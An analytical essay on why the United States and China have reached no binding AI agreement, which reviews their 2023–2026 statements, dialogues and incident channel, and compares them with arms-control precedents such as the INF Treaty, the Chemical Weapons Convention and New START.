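# Sovereignty and national-security barriers to a binding AI agreement between the United States and China

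## What is a binding agreement, and have the United States and China made one on AI?

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no such agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The two countries build the world's most capable AI models, and both governments have acknowledged that the technology carries serious risks. Since 2023 their officials have discussed those risks at an international summit in Britain, a closed meeting in Geneva and a series of meetings between their presidents. They have issued statements, started a dialogue and agreed to open a line for warning each other about accidents.

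An AI agreement between the United States and China could in principle cover almost anything, from a duty to report an accident within a day to a limit on how capable a model either country may build. Whether it is binding depends on how the governments make it, and the rules on that are fairly settled.

### How an agreement becomes binding

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the rules for treaties, most of which grew out of long practice among states. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly, for an agreement that the president may ratify only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators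 present. An executive agreement, which the president concludes without that vote, is equally binding under international law.

The governments must first intend to create legal obligations. Lawyers look for that intention in the wording ("shall" suggests an obligation, "should" does not), in clauses on ratification or withdrawal, and in what the parties do afterwards, such as registering the text with the United Nations. The title is not a reliable guide. Diplomats often use "memorandum of understanding" for papers without legal force, yet the 1963 memorandum that set up the Moscow–Washington hotline was binding from the day it was signed. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had bound themselves through the signed minutes of a meeting, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended to conclude a treaty.

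Each state must also consent through someone with the authority to do so. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have that authority by virtue of their office; other officials generally need written authorization. They may consent by signing, by exchanging letters, or by ratifying, which is a formal confirmation after the country's own approval procedure. The agreement must then enter into force, on the date or under the conditions the parties wrote into it. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it is still not in force.

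A binding agreement does not have to be written. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. Such cases are rare, because without a text it is hard to show that a state intended to be bound.

A binding agreement rests on sovereignty, a state's authority to decide its own affairs without outside control. Foreign inspectors, for example, may not enter a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou without permission from the government there. The principle of state consent follows from sovereignty: international rules bind a state only if it has accepted them. Most governments have banned anti-personnel landmines by treaty, but the ban does not bind the United States or China because neither joined. A state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding agreement. International judges held as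 early as 1923, in a case about the Kiel Canal, that the power to make binding promises is part of sovereignty, and they rejected the still common view that such promises take sovereignty away. The government gives up some freedom of action, but does so by choice.

A political commitment is a promise that governments make to each other without treating it as legally binding. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed this long text on borders, security and human rights, which stated that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty. Breaking such a promise damages a government's reputation and may provoke retaliation, but it does not break the law.

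An agreement can be binding, verified or enforced without being the other two. Verification means checking whether a party is complying, and enforcement means penalising a party that is not. The Biological Weapons Convention binds both the United States and China but has no inspectors. The American government treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, yet international inspectors checked Iranian sites more closely than under almost any treaty. World Trade Organization rules are binding and have a form of enforcement, since the organisation can authorise an injured member to retaliate with tariffs. Probably nobody could enforce an AI agreement against either the United States or China, both of which hold a veto in the UN Security Council. That is a reason to doubt how much the agreement would achieve, but it does not affect whether the agreement would be binding.

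### The joint record, item by item

| Item | Text | Legal status | Verification | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | One text, endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union | Political commitment | None | Further summits; an international scientific report |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No joint text | No commitment | None | No second round before President Biden left office |
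| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use, November 2024 | One agreed sentence | Political commitment | None | None announced |
| AI dialogue, Beijing, May 2026 | Separate national accounts | Political commitment | None | First session in September 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Washington, September 2026 | Parallel national texts, nearly identical | Political commitment | None | Round due in November; neither side has announced that it met |
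| Incident channel, Washington, September 2026 | Parallel national texts, nearly identical | Political commitment | None | No published staffing, threshold or procedure |
| Humans in military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | No joint text; an American description only | At most a political commitment | None | No explanation of how it would work |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and they resolved to work together to identify the risks. They did not commit to any specific action or limit, so there was nothing to verify. Even this loose agreement did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States declined.

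Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser at the time, gave an inside account of the two items of 2024 in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He described the Geneva session as the first of its kind. Diplomats and experts from both countries discussed AI risks at length and produced no significant results, though they identified areas that needed more work.

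At their last meeting, in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan conceded that this looks easy to agree on, since hardly anyone argues for handing nuclear weapons to a machine, but the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He said this was because Chinese officials routinely distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing China would visibly break with Russia on the issue.

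Sullivan, who helped bring the statement about, concluded that the two countries can manage a risk together while competing hard. His evidence supports a gloomier reading equally well. Agreeing on the sentence took a year, even though it did not require either military to change anything it was known to be doing or give either side a right to check the other. An agreement limiting what either country may build would have to overcome the same distrust with much more at stake. The statement is clearly not legally binding, because the leaders affirmed a principle without undertaking to do or refrain from anything, and there was no instrument to ratify or bring into force.

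### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 restarted official contact on AI. The United States and China agreed there to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

The two sides emphasized different things about the visit. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) advertised benefits for workers, farmers and industry, and reported that the leaders would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Chinese commentators used the same phrase and applied it to AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with moving AI issues into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The phrase has since mattered more to Beijing, and Chinese officials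 now cite it as the reason for talking about AI at all.

Outside specialists were cautious about the new channels. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum hosted at Stanford University, described their "uncertain promise." The caution was reasonable, because two months later no session had taken place and Asia Times (2026) still described the dialogue as planned. Chow reported that former American officials argued talks would serve Washington by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument is sensible for an American audience, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to say little once the talks begin.

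### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the most specific wording so far. The two sides had already held their first AI session during their eighth round of trade consultations, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry disclosed on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on an incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). For now, therefore, the officials who negotiate tariffs also handle AI safety. It helps that they meet often, but they do not run the armed forces or the intelligence services, whose conduct a serious limit would have to cover.

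At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and could continue exchanging views about risks and benefits. Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that they should keep talking. Both remarks come from the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, which match almost clause for clause. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange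 views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts, published on consecutive days, differ in small ways. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese list has them agreeing on its establishment. The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November, the Chinese "in" November. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, which his administration applies to advanced AI in general and not only to systems far more capable than humans. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The Chinese government continued to write "AI". The two governments can hold a dialogue while using different terms, but a binding agreement would need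 to define what it covers.

The promise of an incident channel is the best candidate in the record for a binding commitment, because "agree to establish" describes a definite act. But neither government has produced a signed instrument, a date for opening the channel or any sign that it meant to take on a legal duty. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Even if the promise were binding, it would only require the governments to open the channel, since neither text obliges anyone to use it.

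Berkowitz noted that some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and added that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The comparison is too generous to the new channel, because the negotiators of 1963 settled much more on paper before anyone sent a message. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the AI line, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article also quoted a warning from Christopher LaRoche, who had written on the subject for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a shared idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel is meant to reduce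 this danger, so its value depends mostly on the missing details.

The clearest call to fill in the missing details came from the Chinese side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, set out what the November round might discuss. It says the two countries would need a common scale of risk, beginning with what counts as a major risk. They would also need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. The commentary says the mechanism cannot remain a verbal promise, which comes close to asking for an obligation. China's foreign ministry has not adopted this position.

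Bessent's list, given in New York on 10 November, overlaps only partly with Yuyuan Tantian's. Both include incident alerts. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a voice, which fits China's official position. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump had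 said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The Washington summit may still produce a signed document in a related field. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication. Neither government presented it as an AI measure.

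### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, and he counted it among the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

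He described the understanding in three ways that are not equivalent. In the first, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the third, neither country should start a "major military operation" unless a human is involved. A ship's defence system that picks out and shoots down an incoming drone by itself would break the first version but might well be acceptable under the other two. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves a list of targets that he has no time to read. The 2024 sentence covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it called for human control.

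The Chinese official readout has none of this. In the English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", without mentioning military decisions. The report presents this as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as something the two men agreed. A fuller Chinese-language report by two Xinhua journalists, 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, has the same sentence and nothing on military use. It also says Trump proposed more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", so the journalists kept Trump's term for his remarks and used their own for Xi's.

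Trump gave another version at a White House press conference on 20 November. He said he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report by a Russian state agency. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he had rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants rules between the two countries but no global body above them. But an agreement to write rules later is different from an agreement on a rule about military decisions, and Xinhua reported neither.

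No joint text of the Shenzhen understanding has appeared. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work. The two sides' accounts may differ because the leaders discussed military decisions and Beijing left the subject out of its account, or because Bessent turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more specific. Both explanations seem plausible, and the public evidence does not settle the question. In 2024, Beijing accepted a sentence about weapons as a joint statement, which counts somewhat against Bessent's version.

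Treasury Secretary Bessent's televised account does not establish a legally binding agreement, even if it is accurate. An oral agreement between two presidents can bind their countries, but someone would have to show that both presidents meant it to, and Bessent's recollection does not show what China consented to. The understanding is a political commitment if he is right, and an American description of a conversation if he is not.

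The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both Xinhua reports mention the plan but don't list its contents. The plan could eventually include an agreed text on AI.

### Did the November round take place?

Neither government has announced that the dialogue met or published a result. Earlier, on 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. As of 17 November, there was still no date, EconoTimes reported.

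Editors at the Chinese outlet Caixin do not seem to have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, though one could argue that it was, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Five days after the meeting, Caixin ran *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, with a caption that still gave November as the date of the next dialogue.

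Officials may have met without announcing it. But in September, the Chinese commerce ministry disclosed the first session within days of the trade talks where it took place, so a longer silence is some evidence that the second has been delayed. News is most likely to come at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

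## When have the two countries accepted binding limits on their own security?

Great powers have sometimes accepted binding limits on matters important to their security, although sceptics of an AI treaty often argue that sovereignty prevents this. The announcements of 2026 fit the sceptics' view, but earlier treaties do not. Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear missiles by treaty for decades and let each other's officers inspect the bases. The United States and China both joined a treaty that admits foreign inspectors to chemical plants and, on paper, to any building in the country. There have also been important refusals, and we can learn more about AI by comparing them with the accepted limits than by studying either group alone.

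| Agreement | What it limited | Who could inspect | What it left out | How to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nuclear weapons and the plants that make their fuel | An international authority | American bombs, until controls were working | No exit clause | Soviet refusal |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making and keeping biological weapons | Nobody | Defensive research | Three months' notice | In force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
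| Inspection protocol to that convention, 2001 | No new weapons; it added declarations and visits | An international body | Sensitive areas within a site | Never in force | American refusal |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | American and Soviet officers, at listed sites | Missiles on ships and aircraft; warheads | Six months' notice | Worked for decades; the United States left in 2019 |
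| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | International inspectors | Peaceful chemistry; tear gas for policing; sensitive areas | 90 days' notice | In force |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear warheads and launchers | American and Russian officers, at declared bases | Short-range nuclear weapons | Three months' notice | Expired in February 2026 |

### Moscow and the Baruch Plan

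In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and every plant that could turn it into weapons material. President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations. The committee had left out enforcement to avoid implying mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Baruch added a demand for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators that no member of the Security Council could veto.

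Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would simply ban atomic weapons. The two plans differed most in who had to go first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners and give up its bomb project while the Americans still held their weapons. Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs in exchange for a promise. Truman refused any deal that removed American weapons without a guarantee against Soviet ones, according to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it is a little unfair to describe the episode as only a Soviet refusal.

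Moscow said it objected to inspection and to losing its veto, but it gave way on inspection sooner than most accounts suggest. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed meeting in July 1946 that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which he said could not guarantee peace. Documents from Stalin's files in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that this position shifted that autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that they looked weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies "in the Security Council system", where the Soviet Union had a veto.

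The veto was therefore the harder point. Baruch argued that no country should be able to shield itself from penalties for atomic violations and that a simple majority should decide, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Soviet officials could see that they would be outvoted. When the UN's atomic commission voted on Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946, ten members were in favour and only Poland joined the Soviet Union in abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The following March, Gromyko told the Security Council that a majority on the control agency might make one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill.

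Moscow probably would not have signed even if it had kept the veto. Its main objection was probably the unequal starting position, and the veto gave it a more respectable reason to refuse. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The Wilson Center's historians caution that the care Soviet leaders took over the negotiations does not show that they wanted an agreement. The evidence that a compromise was possible is weaker. A former scientific adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), recalled a Soviet proposal of 1947 that greatly resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check civilian nuclear plants.

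### The missiles both sides destroyed

By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in nuclear strength. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, including those with conventional warheads. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Both went down to zero, which required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

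Inspections continued for thirteen years. Officers from each side counted the other's missiles, watched them being destroyed and could visit listed bases at short notice, at first up to twenty times a year. Each side also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories, the Americans at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah.

Early in 1987, American negotiators wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere. Soviet secrecy was expected to be the obstacle, but when Soviet officials showed that they might accept, the Reagan administration had second thoughts, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American weapons plants and intelligence facilities. That August, it dropped the demand and settled for inspections at a list of agreed sites.

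The missiles were still militarily useful. The American Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and Soviet commanders feared it. But the missiles were expendable because each side could hit much the same targets from submarines or with long-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. Each side could also remove and keep the nuclear material from its warheads before destroying a missile.

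Either party could leave the treaty if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The United States did so in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, well before the dispute over that missile began. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, defended the withdrawal before the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In remarks attached to the *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he said that Russian violations had created "an intolerable disadvantage" and that American missiles of the formerly banned ranges were now close to deployment. Still, the treaty removed an entire class of weapons and lasted 31 years, which is strong evidence against the claim that great powers never accept binding limits on their own security.

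### Washington and the biological inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention required the United States to give up very little. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers considered them unreliable and thought the nuclear arsenal was a sufficient deterrent. The United States joined the convention in 1975 and China joined in 1984. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union was able to sign it and then run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

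From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol to fill the gap. Under the 2001 draft, which was about two hundred pages long, governments would declare their biodefence sites and certain other laboratories. They would also host visits to sites picked at random by a new organisation, and admit investigators if another country alleged a violation. The host could protect secrets by covering equipment or closing off rooms.

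On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said no redrafting could fix it. He argued that visits would not catch a cheat but would put American companies' trade secrets and the country's biodefence work at risk. In December the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

Mahley's technical point was sound, because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a visitor who sees it clean and idle learns little about what it held last month. But the government also had projects to shield. That September, *New York Times* reporters revealed that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small production plant made from commercial parts, both as defensive research. A rival government probably would not have believed that explanation, even if an inspector did.

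European allies had been ready to accept the draft. China criticised the American decision, though its own negotiators had shown little enthusiasm for intrusive visits. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States and China both deposited their ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, which made them founding members. The convention requires its parties to destroy any chemical weapons they hold and the plants that made them. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention is the closest existing model for an AI agreement between the two countries because it binds both, covers private industry, and gives international inspectors the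 right to enter sites.

Routine inspections apply to sites that governments have declared. The convention ranks chemicals in three schedules, the first of which contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and companies make Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in bulk. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which may last up to 96 hours. A Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours' notice, and the inspection may last up to 24 hours. The inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 production. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 of these industrial inspections a year.

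A challenge inspection can take place anywhere, including at a military base. One party accuses another, names the site and asks the OPCW to send a team. The accused country has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours.

The host can still do much to protect itself. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. After they land, it has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let them in. Once they are inside, it can lock away papers, cover displays, log off computers and open only a random selection of rooms, which the drafters called "managed access". If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a chemical weapon. Four and a half days is long enough to move files or drums,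 but probably not to remove every chemical trace from a production line.

No government has publicly requested a challenge inspection, even after Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Requesting one is risky because, if the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim to be innocent and may ask for an inspection in return. So the most far-reaching clause that Washington and Beijing have ever accepted has not been tested in practice.

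### The American exceptions

The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997 and attached 28 conditions. In October 1998, Congress passed the law that puts the convention into effect. Together, the conditions and the law narrowed what the United States had agreed to.

The 1998 law allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such exception and does not permit reservations to its articles. No president has publicly refused a challenge inspection on this ground, but one who did would be acting legally under U.S. law while breaking the treaty.

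American law also bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW normally has samples analysed by at least two laboratories it has approved. Some of these are American, so analysis could still go ahead, but the accusing country would have to trust laboratories in the country it had accused. If the owner of a site refuses entry, the government must get a warrant, and for a challenge inspection it must show probable cause, as in a criminal case. The warrant requirement is easier to reconcile with the convention than the ban on exporting samples, because the convention takes account of constitutional limits on searches.

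Arms-control specialists complained that other countries would copy the exceptions. The sample rule at least has a political defence, because it was among the Senate's conditions and may have helped to win votes. There is no such defence for the president's power to refuse, because Congress added it eighteen months after the United States had joined.

Two facts made it easier for the United States to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing chemical stockpile in 1985, long before the convention existed, so the treaty mainly obliged the country to finish the work it had begun. That took until July 2023, eleven years past the final deadline. The American chemical industry also supported the convention. Its representatives had helped to work out the inspection rules, and companies stood to lose exports if the country stayed outside. The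 drug industry, by contrast, lobbied against the random visits in the biological weapons protocol.

### China's record

China declared that it had destroyed its former chemical weapons production facilities and that it held no stockpile. It has since hosted several hundred OPCW inspections, mostly at commercial plants.

China had its own reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, including a legal claim against Japan. Japanese troops abandoned hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War, and some have injured people who dug them up. The convention requires the country that left such weapons behind to pay for their destruction. Japan agreed to do so in 1999, but the work is years behind schedule.

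Chinese diplomats had worried during the negotiations that other countries would use challenge inspections to spy or harass. The worry became more concrete in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before China agreed to a search in a Saudi port. The search found no such ingredients, and Chinese officials still bring up the incident.

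In recent annual reports, the State Department has declined to certify that China is meeting its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses. This is not an accusation that China has a stockpile, and the United States has not requested a challenge inspection to resolve its doubts. China tolerates the inspections it agreed to in 1993 but objects when other members expand the OPCW's role by majority vote. In 2018 it voted with the minority against letting the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

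Another agreement suggests that China can accept limits on its army too. In the same week of April 1997, it signed a treaty with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that capped the troops and heavy weapons each side could keep within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and provided for inspections. Strategic missile forces were exempt. China wanted calm on that frontier, and the cap did not apply to the coast facing Taiwan, where it expected trouble.

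### What separates acceptance from refusal?

Low military value makes limits easier to accept, and it largely explains the chemical and biological bans. It cannot explain the INF Treaty or New START, since nuclear missiles were the weapons Washington and Moscow prized most. In those two cases, each side kept enough other forces to do the same job. A more accurate condition is that a government must be able to meet its main security needs after complying. Stalin did not think the Soviet Union could do that without an atomic bomb.

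Equal positions seem to matter more. Both missile treaties set the same ceiling for each side, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same rules for everyone. The Baruch Plan would have kept the American monopoly on atomic weapons in place. The text of the biological protocol would have treated countries equally, but American officials saw it as unequal because the United States had the largest biotechnology industry and the most biodefence work to expose.

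Every accepted agreement that has inspections limits inspectors' access to protected sites. The biological weapons protocol did too, but the United States still rejected it. Such limits make inspections more tolerable, but they don't help if a government believes the inspections won't detect violations. Any scheme for checking AI will also have to solve that problem.

An easy exit is the least informative feature, because nearly every modern arms treaty has one. It is better seen as a minimum requirement for agreement. Penalties distinguish the cases more clearly. Baruch wanted automatic punishment that a great power could not block. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW can suspend a member's rights and refer a grave case to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Neither country has accepted a security treaty that lets outsiders impose serious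 punishment on it against its will.

These conditions are rough guides because there are so few cases. Judged by them, an AI agreement looks difficult. Both militaries want AI, neither government has an old stockpile it was planning to scrap, and a freeze would favour whichever country was ahead when it began, a complaint Moscow made about nuclear controls in 1946. But the gap between the United States and China in AI is much narrower than the gap between a country with nuclear weapons and one without, and negotiators do not have to start with a freeze.

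### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Each could inspect the other's forces at short notice up to eighteen times a year.

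Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he promised to respect its limits. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms-control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. American officials could no longer be sure of Russia's warhead numbers. Their report for 2024 concluded that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit slightly for part of the year, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

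New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, without verification. Trump first called this a good idea, then declined and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

DiNanno gave the American reasons the next day. He said the treaty had covered nearly all deployed American nuclear weapons, but only a fraction of Russia's and none of China's. He accused China of using the years of "legally binding" American and Russian restraint to build up its own arsenal. The build-up is real. NTI cites a Pentagon estimate that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads. It is much less clear whether the treaty encouraged it, since China had other reasons to expand, including American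 missile defences.

DiNanno also recalled that in 1991 and 1992 the American and Russian presidents promised to cut their short-range nuclear weapons. These were political commitments with no legal force, and he said that Russia ignored its side. By his account Russia also violated the INF Treaty, which was binding, so whether inspections were taking place seems to have mattered more than whether an agreement was legally binding.

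Sovereignty played little part in the American case against New START. DiNanno praised the treaty's inspections but objected that an equal limit with Russia no longer gave the United States an equal position when a third power's arsenal was growing without limits. Putin's demand about Britain and France reflected the same reasoning. China rejects three-way reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller. A two-country AI agreement would face less of this problem as long as the United States and China stay well ahead of everyone else. Dumbacher, in *Nukes Without Limits*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the treaty's end does not rule out applying its lessons to relations with China.

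### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, they also met Putin there, and the three leaders issued a "Declaration toward Peace". Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk. The White House also released the declaration, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The absence of a joint text on AI is more noticeable because the leaders agreed on this one the same day.

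In the third point they called state consent and the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance" and said that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". None of the three countries belongs to the court, and all three governments object to its power to try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. The court has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023.

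The declaration is a political commitment. The leaders "reaffirmed", "recognized" and "concurred", and they pledged to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin told reporters that it had no ambitious goals and that no one would force countries to comply with its decisions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Critics saw a pact among the powerful. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, told Reuters. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) wrote that the three men agreed on little except that none of them should answer to courts, weaker countries or treaty limits. He is persuasive about courts but goes too far on treaties, which the text does not reject.

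The declaration suggests that the two governments would be very unlikely to accept an AI agreement that let an international court settle disputes, or let an agency order a company in California or Hangzhou to shut down a model. The INF Treaty and New START had neither feature. American and Russian officers carried out the inspections, and the two governments took disagreements to a joint commission, where each had to consent to the result.

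## Why does the United States resist a binding AI agreement?

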